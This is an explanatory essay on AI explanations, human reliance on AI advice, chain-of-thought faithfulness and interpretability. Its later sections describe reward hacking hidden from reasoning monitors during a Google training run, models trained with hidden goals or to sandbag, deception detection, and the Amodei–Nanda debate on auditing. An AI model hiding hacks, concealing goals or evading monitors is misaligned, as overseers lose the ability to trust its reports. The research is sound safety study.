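In the group that saw only the overall advice, f was 64.9% and d was 11.6 percentage points. In the group that saw everything, f was 74.1% and d was 12.8 points. The increase in following therefore accounts for 4.6 points of the improvement, and better discernment for less than half a point. The change in discernment is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

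People still made more correct judgements, because they more often followed an adviser that was more accurate than they were. Someone who accepted all of the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The benefit turns into a loss if the adviser gets worse. Suppose the same system were right only 40% of the time on cars from another country. Accepting 84% of the advice instead of 74% would then reduce the random follower's correct decisions from about 45% to 43%. A company that had seen only the original result would not expect this drop.

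The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. People still treated it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, seeing this raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing the assessments disagree had almost no effect. Both assessments came from the same language model, so they were closer to a repeated opinion than to two independent ones.

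### How to measure discernment

Researchers can separate discernment from agreement more directly by asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice. They can then count how often people who were initially wrong switched to right advice, and how often those who were initially right rejected wrong advice. People who only become more agreeable will switch to right advice more often but reject wrong advice less often, while people who become more discerning can improve on both measures.

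*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, about half of which used this pair of measures. The methods tested in the studies had mixed effects. Explanations that list the important features or show similar examples had no clear effect on appropriate reliance in several of the studies. Requiring people to think before they see the advice, or giving them a second opinion, worked better.

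How researchers measure understanding matters just as much. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, showed 236 people a model's predictions of house prices, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. The most successful kind showed how far a house's features would have to change for the prediction to change, and gave a range of values instead of a single one. People who saw these ranges estimated the true prices better than people without explanations, and later chose more often to let the model decide. But they were no better at guessing what price the model would predict for a new house.

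Röber and colleagues count the better price estimates as better understanding of the model. That seems generous, because people can also improve their estimates by staying closer to a good prediction, even if they don't know where it came from. The apartment experiments had the opposite pattern. People who could predict the model well used it no better than others, so predicting what a model will do and using its advice well are evidently different skills.

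### Why people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. If people had enough discernment, the combination would beat either one alone. The average difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. The combinations tended to do better than both partners when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI when the AI was stronger.

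The used cars show how the losses arise. Overriding right advice costs one correct decision, and overriding wrong advice gains one:

team's accuracy = AI's accuracy − overrides of right advice + overrides of wrong advice

Across all four groups, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their accuracy was therefore 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%. When there are two possible answers, a person is more accurate than the AI only if more than half of their overrides correct a mistake. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct. If the AI is right 95% of the time, someone who overrides it at random will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

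The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), even though the models were more capable.

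In the newer collection, AI help improved people's results over working alone by more when it came with explanations. This is weak evidence for explanations. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because studies that use explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The comparison with people working alone also can't show whether explanations helped people judge when the AI was right or only made them agree with it more often. When an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, as happened with the used cars.

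### The cost of checking

The results so far might suggest that people are incapable of using explanations critically. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, disagree. They argue that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking the advice is worth the effort. In a simplified form, and assuming that a check always finds the mistake, it is worth checking when

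p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is what the person loses by accepting wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking. If a wrong answer costs someone a 50-cent bonus, and they think the advice is wrong one time in five, checking is worth at most 10 cents of effort to them. Many participants in online experiments are probably sensible not to check.

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the model's answer easier to check. It can also increase overreliance if it looks so competent that people think an error is less likely and see less reason to check. The charts in the bar exam study probably did this, since they made the model look thorough without making its mistakes easier to find.

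Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, but in harder mazes, the explanation reduced this overreliance. Two studies varied how hard the explanation was to follow, and easier explanations reduced overreliance more. Another study varied the payment for correct answers, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the payment was higher. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand or the mazes were harder.

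This may also explain why earlier experiments found no benefit. In those experiments, checking the explanation was nearly as much work as doing the task. In some, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In others, people estimated how many calories a meal contained, and the explanation listed the calories for each ingredient, which they also had to guess.

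Mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, though, because finding a route can take minutes, but anyone can check a given route by tracing it with a finger to see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation of a car's price can't be checked this way. It may be right that the seats are worn, but the buyer still won't know whether the price is fair. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest that their explanations described how the system had reached its advice without adding any evidence about the car.

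Giving people evidence directly may therefore work better. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims or call for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw explanations of the verdicts, another saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict.

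People accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 38 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the used cars. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and since every group could open the documents, the study can't prove that the documents were the cause. But people did use them. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that gave links to outside pages, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on them.

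The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people accepted the verdicts, but it did affect how much they checked. Without a written explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. People who said they trusted the system more also relied less on the documents, much as operators in Muir and Moray's milk plant watched the automation less when they trusted it. An explanation that summarises the evidence well saves time but makes readers more dependent on the summary.

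### When explanations help

An explanation that merely persuades people to follow advice more often will improve their decisions if the system is more accurate than they are. It doesn't have to be informative for this. Helping people catch mistakes is harder, and the experiments suggest four conditions for it:

- The explanation points to something in the case itself that the person can check.
- Checking it takes clearly less effort than doing the task without help.
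- The person knows enough about the subject to judge what they find.
- A mistake matters enough to be worth the effort.

These conditions also assume that the explanation is true of the system, which is often in doubt.

Professionals who work with images can meet all four. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) compared experts who saw only an AI system's predictions with experts who also saw heatmaps of the parts of an image that had influenced them. In a factory task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heatmaps. Radiologists also did better with heatmaps in 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for signs of lung lesions. A heatmap shows an expert where to look, and the expert can then judge that spot without knowing anything about the network.

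The experts could also have made fewer errors by following an accurate system more often, so these results alone do not prove that they became better at recognising its mistakes. But expertise plausibly matters. In Mishra and colleagues' study, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used non-experts, so the disappointing results for explanations may be partly due to participants' lack of expertise.

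In the apartment experiments, the visible formula no longer did harm when people estimated the price first, presumably because they had already looked at the apartment properly. But making people think before they see the advice can also make them rely less on good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice, and in which people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose the design its users said they trusted most would probably have chosen a worse one.

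In some tasks, even a good explanation gives the user little to check. A radiologist can look at the spot a heatmap highlights and decide whether there is a lesion. A doctor who learns that a sepsis alert is based on a fast heart rate can confirm the heart rate, and may remember that the patient has just climbed the stairs. But the doctor can't check whether the patient will have sepsis tomorrow, and has to decide today how far to rely on the forecast.

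## Whether accounts of an AI model's workings are accurate

An explanation of a model's output is faithful to the degree that it describes the process that produced the output. If a sepsis alert is attributed to a patient's fast heart rate, a doctor can confirm the heart rate at the bedside, but someone has to investigate the model to find out whether the alert depended on it. An explanation can be clear and medically sensible without being faithful, because the model may have used something else.

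The usual test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied it to a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's language models. The model was explaining some code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first input, then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Perhaps the names "max" and "min" had misled the model. If so, renaming the inputs "a" and "b" should prevent the mistake. The researchers collected 30 responses to each version, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time:

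effect of the names = 26/30 − 1/30 ≈ 83 percentage points

Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. A programmer who knows this can predict which other code Gemma is likely to misread.

The test works only if the edit changes just one thing. It also doesn't show what happens inside the network between the names and the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that tests of faithfulness measure the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its internal functioning. That is true of the test on Gemma, and Karvonen and colleagues claim nothing about its internal computation. But someone who only wants to know when Gemma will misread code doesn't need an account of that computation.

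Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to someone and asking them to predict the model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this task. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for an input, as people in the apartment experiments did when they guessed the model's prices. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one output and its explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what users need, since they usually read an explanation of one case before dealing with the next.

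### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's prediction. In 2018, researchers published a simple check that compares maps for a trained network with maps for an untrained one that has the same architecture but random parameters. The untrained network has learned nothing, so if the maps for the trained network show what it has learned, the two sets should look different.

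Schuster and Boge (2025) report in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the results were strikingly similar for most kinds of saliency map. Such a map may neatly outline the animal in a photograph, but it describes the photograph and not the network, so it doesn't show what the network will do with another photograph. Schuster and Boge also mention maps that changed when researchers shifted all the input values by a constant, although the prediction stayed the same. In another case they mention, nearly identical maps accompanied two radically different predictions.

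Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a network's predictions, so researchers can't simply mark explanations right or wrong. One response is to compare several methods. Schuster and Boge argue that an explanation is trustworthy only if different methods with the same goal agree on it. If X(z) and Y(z) are two methods' explanations of the same case z, in a comparable form, the distance between them should be below some tolerance:

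d(X(z), Y(z)) < ε

Popular tools often don't meet this requirement. In some studies, LIME's explanations rarely matched those from SHAP, a tool that divides a prediction among the input's features.

Schuster and Boge point out that agreement between methods is also insufficient, because all of them may give the same wrong explanation. They therefore require each method to give similar explanations for similar cases and models, and different explanations for different ones. The 2018 check tests the second requirement. Three heatmap methods that all trace the outlines of objects would agree about every photograph, even if the network were untrained. Agreement is evidence for an explanation only if the methods would probably have disagreed had it been wrong.

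Two tools may explain a model's answers differently even though both predict those answers well, because more than one explanation can fit the same prediction. This makes disagreement between tools harder to interpret than Schuster and Boge suggest when they write that explanations that fail their tests cannot be considered reliable.

Schuster and Boge also hold that consistency is, in general, the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. This seems too pessimistic. Karvonen and colleagues did not know the true cause of Gemma's mistake either, but they could test an explanation by renaming the inputs. Researchers can similarly blank out the part of an X-ray that a heatmap highlights and see whether the prediction changes, though the blank patch itself may affect the prediction. Even a faithful heatmap supports only limited predictions, because it shows which part of the image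 the network used but not which feature of that part mattered. A radiologist couldn't tell from it whether the network would still work with a scanner that makes brighter images.

### Whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates this text in the same way as any other text. The chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

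In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by planting a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same basic design with 12 models whose developers have published their parameters:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
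4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

In Anthropic's test, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figures were higher, averaging 69.7% over 10,276 cases and ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, so a model's rate of acknowledgement is not fixed. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model or a more lenient judge could explain the difference.

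The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Young searched for keywords first and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models, the average rose to 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figure rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, even if the model then presents the answer as its own conclusion.

Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as coming from a professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The last figure may be too low. Those hints changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs, about 11%. If a model switched to the hinted answer by accident in 2% of runs, nearly a fifth of the 650 cases would have had no influence to acknowledge. Young used settings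 meant to make answers repeatable, so accidental switches probably made up a smaller share than that.

What can a reader infer when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint? Suppose hints change the answer 30% of the time, about the average in Young's study, and that the model never cites a hint that made no difference. If u is the share of influential hints that go unmentioned, then

P(the hint mattered | no mention) = 0.3u / (0.3u + 0.7)

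If a model that acknowledges 70% of influential hints doesn't mention a hint, the probability that the hint influenced its answer falls from 30% to about 11%. If the model acknowledges only 25%, the probability falls only to about 24%, so the reader learns very little. A mention is much more informative. It suggests that removing the hint would change the answer, which is easy to check.

People who read only the final answer see even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the answer only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint. They may, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

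Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied it on ordinary test questions. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justifies it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

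An incomplete account can still help people predict a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a related case, such as a heart patient with slightly different details. The explanations contained useful information for every model in the study. They also included information that an outside observer could not have supplied. However, the second model can sometimes work out the likely answer without the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* discusses. A high rate of correct predictions therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate without explanations.

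Reading a model's reasoning can also help people catch misconduct. OpenAI researchers report in *CoT Monitoring* that a language model that read another model's reasoning was much better at detecting cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only that model's actions and outputs.

### Google's training run

The cheating in OpenAI's study was reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Models often discuss such shortcuts in their reasoning, so a developer may want to penalise them for doing so.

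Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates how training pressure on a model's reasoning affects the model. During a small training run, which was not part of any released model, wording related to hacking fell by 61% in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that training was reducing the hacking.

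Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and hacks increased by the same percentage as the signs of them did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while hacks it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Wording about hacking fell far more, by 61%, so the model must also have written less about hacking when it still mentioned a hack, or when it didn't hack at all.

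The pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in hacking-related wording, because the amount of such wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. These were small runs, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

A monitor that relied entirely on such mentions could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end. A reader therefore has to know how the developer trained the model, which the reasoning doesn't reveal, to judge how strongly the absence of a mention suggests that there was no hack.

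### How a model adds 36 and 59

Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers can study its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic identified features, which are patterns in these activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they influenced one another.

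Claude used two paths at once to add two numbers ending in 6 and 9. One path estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, 5. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when someone asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

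Claude answered an addition problem correctly and explained a valid way to add, but it had not used that method. Checking whether the answer and the explanation were correct would not have revealed this. Anthropic suggests that the explanation differed from the method because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do it "in its head" without such guidance.

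The two accounts predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and can make this mistake only in sums that require carrying. Claude could get 85 or 105 if its rough estimate were off, and could make a similar mistake in a sum without carrying, such as 31 + 52. This prediction is inferred from the mechanism, and Anthropic does not report having tested it.

The mechanism may also differ between models, so an account of one model's arithmetic may not apply to another. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix, and proposed that they add by combining positions on it, much like adding hours on a clock face. This may be compatible with Anthropic's account, since a helix can represent both a number's size, as distance along it, and its place in a repeating cycle.

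Anthropic tested some of its other accounts by changing Claude's activations. Claude activated features for Texas when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. This is the same kind of test as renaming the inputs in Gemma's code, except that it changes a step inside the model.

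Accounts of a model's workings are most useful when they help people predict what it will do in unfamiliar cases. Anthropic found that Claude declined to answer by default, and that features for a familiar name suppressed this default. When the researchers artificially activated those features for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, Claude said that he plays chess. The mechanism suggests that Claude is likely to make things up when it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. A user can act on that prediction without understanding the rest of the model.

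Anthropic writes that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools, and that people need hours to analyse a few dozen words. Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence of a calculation. Because the method misses most of the computation, their failure to find one is weaker evidence than the successful swap of Texas for California.

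### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding features. It's a second network that learns to rebuild each activation a from a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … , with most of the f's equal to zero

Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. If a pattern is active mainly in Arabic text, they may call it the Arabic feature. The label is another explanation that could be unfaithful, since the pattern may do something more specific in the network.

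A linear probe is simpler. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as harmful requests and harmless ones, and fit one weight for each number in the activation:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A high score from a probe means that the property is probably present. In 2025, Google DeepMind compared simple probes with classifiers built on the features of sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probes did better, especially with kinds of request missing from the training data, and the company's researchers shifted their effort away from sparse autoencoders.

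The probe therefore predicted better, although it explains less. But a probe can only detect what its designers chose to look for, and they need labelled examples to build it. A sparse autoencoder may reveal something nobody had thought to look for, as the readable rules did in the pneumonia project. Neither tool alone shows that the model uses the information detected. Showing that requires an intervention, such as the swap of Texas for California.

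### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can test tools for examining a model fairly if they know the right answer and the people using the tools do not. In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which developers often use to grade another model's answers during training. Four teams investigated this Claude without knowing its goal, and three found it. The successful teams could study the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only chat with it.

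The successful teams had several advantages at once, so we can't tell whether the internals or the training data made the difference. The result is therefore weaker support for access to a model's workings than it appears. Anthropic does report that the model was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked directly, and that internal analysis found features related to appeasing the reward models' biases.

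A later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), involved models trained to deliberately underperform. Only one team examined the exercise's ten models, and it could not repeat the search once it knew the answers, so nobody could calculate a detection rate. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. The researchers warn that this is weak evidence that the tools would have worked in a real search.

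To measure success rates more reliably, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to reveal it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

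| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, from varied prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's role, from the same kind of prompts | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the helper chose | 51.6% |
| Records of an automatic set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies after researchers pushed the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

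The three best tools did not require access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they sometimes helped a lot. Some models had learned to criticise AI regulation from documents describing that behaviour. The investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools that used only prompts succeeded in 15 of 16.

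More information could also mislead the investigator. Models whose activations were pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In another case, a model cheated on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder found features in it about the format of programming problems. The investigator did not understand what these features meant, so it asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

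The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The investigator found 87% of the behaviours when it used the best tool on models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. It found an average of 22% across all tools in models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, a detection rate of 87% lowers the probability to about 12%, but a rate of 22% lowers it only to about 44%. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden aim, so a real auditor would not know which rate to use. An audit that finds something allows a better prediction, because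 an auditor who suspects that a model favours Russia can test it on new policy questions.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Behaviours planted by extra training may be unusually easy to find, because that training can leave clear traces in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for odd behaviour that arose on its own in responses to real users. An AI investigator tried 5 to 15 edits of each prompt to find what caused the behaviour. In one case, a model had turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". Changing the words to "I love being accepted" kept the story a comedy.

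The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions. Models from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools, and automatically adjusting the prompts and settings overnight did not help.

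The tools did affect individual predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. They usually described both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, without connecting them. Knowing that a model represented "acceptance" and "decline", for example, is not enough to predict whether changing the sentence will save the comedy. One tool's output stated that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that really changed the behaviour.

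This failure is narrower than it may sound, because the predictor could read the activations but not change them, which ruled out interventions like the Texas swap. The restriction was necessary because anyone who could intervene could approximate the right answer instead of predicting it. Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The training improved predictions about other behaviours and prompts, and about whether removing a planted hint would change an answer.

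Someone who has already thought of an edit can skip the explanation and run the edited prompt. A full investigation of one odd behaviour, including all its edits, cost about one or two dollars.

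## Arguments for deploying AI systems, examined step by step

Companies release AI models although nobody can explain most of what happens inside them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this will soon be too dangerous. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful systems work. Part of the essay is an argument about where opaque systems are fit for use, which goes roughly like this:

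1. Training produces a model's mechanisms, so nobody knows precisely why it makes the choices it does.
2. Without that knowledge, nobody can meaningfully predict whether it will take harmful actions that its makers did not intend.
3. Nobody can therefore fully set the limits on its behaviour.
4. Where a few mistakes could do great harm, as in some financial and safety-critical work, it is unfit for use.

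Amodei states the last step more mildly, reporting that people do not use such systems in many of these settings. This supports a conclusion about the systems' fitness only if those people are right not to use them.

The Scientific American essay argued that AI behaviour of every kind is unpredictable because it is unexplainable. Amodei's second step makes that inference only about misaligned behaviour, so it is easier to defend. Researchers can forecast a model's ordinary mistakes from its earlier ones, but a deceptive model's good behaviour so far might be part of the deception. Amodei compares talking to a model to detect deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable.

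People still need a reason to suspect that a particular model is hiding something. Amodei concedes that in 2025 there was little evidence of such deception. Models had lied in experiments where researchers guided their training in somewhat artificial ways, but nobody had seen a general tendency to deceive in order to gain power. He attributes this partly to opacity, because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought. If he is right, opacity hides evidence of honesty as well as of deception, so opacity alone is no basis for judging how worried to be. Some harmful behaviour has since been found without looking inside the models. Anthropic discovered Claude's break-ins at real organisations by searching transcripts, but those models were reckless rather than secretive, so the incidents hardly test the claim about deception.

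The third step leaves out limits that people can impose from outside the system. A bank that lets an AI agent pay invoices can block every payment over $500, whatever the agent tries to do. Such a limit doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with bad medical advice. Amodei's hope that interpretability could narrow the range of possible errors is more persuasive in those cases.

Taken as a general rule, the fourth step conflicts with the crash record of Waymo's driverless cars, which use large neural networks for safety-critical work. Amodei could reply that a general-purpose model does a much wider range of work than a taxi, so no record covers it as well. The problem would then be the range of tasks, and an opaque system with a narrow job could still be fit for high-stakes use.

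Amodei also mentions mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain. A lender that used an unexplainable model would break that law even if the model never made a mistake. The example concerns what lenders owe applicants, so it is not evidence that opaque models are unpredictable.

### The "brain scan" as a release test

Amodei proposes a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick it into breaking its rules. He compares it to an MRI scan, which a doctor can repeat after prescribing a drug to see whether the treatment is working. Developers would likewise alternate between scanning a model and training it. He expects such tests to become a key part of how companies decide whether to deploy their most capable models. He does not want governments to require the tests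 yet, because it is unclear what a law should require, and would settle for making companies disclose how they test.

Releasing a model because its scan was clean means inferring trustworthiness from transparency, which is justified only if the scan rarely misses anything serious. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the researchers had found about 3% at most. The features they found are probably among the common ones, so they may account for much more than 3% of what the model usually does. But a dangerous tendency that appears once in a million conversations would probably be in the other 97%.

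The MRI comparison also has a flaw, which Amodei partly acknowledges in a footnote. A doctor can repeat a scan as often as necessary because a tumour does not adapt to the scanner. Training, however, can change a model so that the scan no longer detects a fault that is still there. Google's small training run had this effect on written reasoning, reducing talk of hacking without reducing the hacking itself. Amodei therefore says developers should treat the scan like a hidden test set. They should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results, and should not consult it too many times while adjusting one model.

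How many times is too many? Suppose a scan catches a certain fault nine times out of ten, and a developer retrains the model ten times without removing the fault. If each scan is independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A developer who then releases the version that passed the scan is still releasing a faulty model. To judge the scan result, outsiders would need to know how many earlier versions failed, and a developer can easily leave that number out of an announcement.

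To close the gap, researchers would have to test the scan on models whose faults they know but the examiners do not, and publish how many faults it missed. Ideally, the faults would have arisen in ordinary training. The closest trials so far used planted behaviours, and an AI investigator's success varied so much with how they were planted that no single detection rate would apply to a real release.

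### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that only interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. Nanda (2025) gives up that belief in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post written in a personal capacity the month after Amodei's essay. He still finds the reasoning behind it appealing, since a clever deceiver can say whatever its examiners want to hear, but faking its own thoughts seems much harder. He objects that people apply a strict standard to behavioural tests and forget to apply it to internal ones. Interpretability tools also produce errors, and networks use the same numbers to represent so many concepts that researchers struggle to separate them.

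The hardest problem is proving that a network contains no deception. An examiner who finds no signs of it must still ask how much of the network the search covered. In the discussion under the post, one reader suggested that somebody who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the understood part. Another answered that no explanation so far had captured more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny pieces of a model that it was meant to explain. Nanda added that apparent understanding can include things nobody has understood, such as a feature whose label does not quite match its meaning.

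Behavioural tests also have more room for improvement than the terrorist comparison suggests. Nanda proposes questioning many copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers, tempting a model with a chance to misbehave, and editing its written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested. The last method targets evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which makes results like those for Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret.

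Nanda wrote his post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After a closer reading, he decided that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this, so he corrected the post's framing and kept its arguments. The correction is fair, because Amodei wants scans used alongside other methods and says in another footnote that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk.

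Amodei and Nanda disagree mostly about how good interpretability tools will get, and they use different standards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Nanda takes high reliability to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A scan that caught nine in ten problems would be a success by Amodei's standard but fall far short of Nanda's.

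Nanda recommends combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability, which makes different errors from the other checks. Suppose every check misses one deceptive model in five. If the checks fail independently, two of them together miss one in 25, and five miss fewer than one in 1,000. But if one deceptive model in ten can fool every check, adding more checks will never bring the miss rate below one in ten. Engineers had the same problem with separately written versions of a program. The value of another check therefore depends less on how good it is alone than on what it catches that the others miss.

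If a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically on every test anyone runs, more analysis of those tests can't tell them apart, as another reader pointed out, but looking inside the models might. That possibility is a better reason for looking inside than any general ranking of methods. Developers also put much more effort into making a model's answers sound friendly than into shaping its activations, so the activations may be less misleading. That advantage lasts only as long as developers follow Amodei's advice not to train on the activations.

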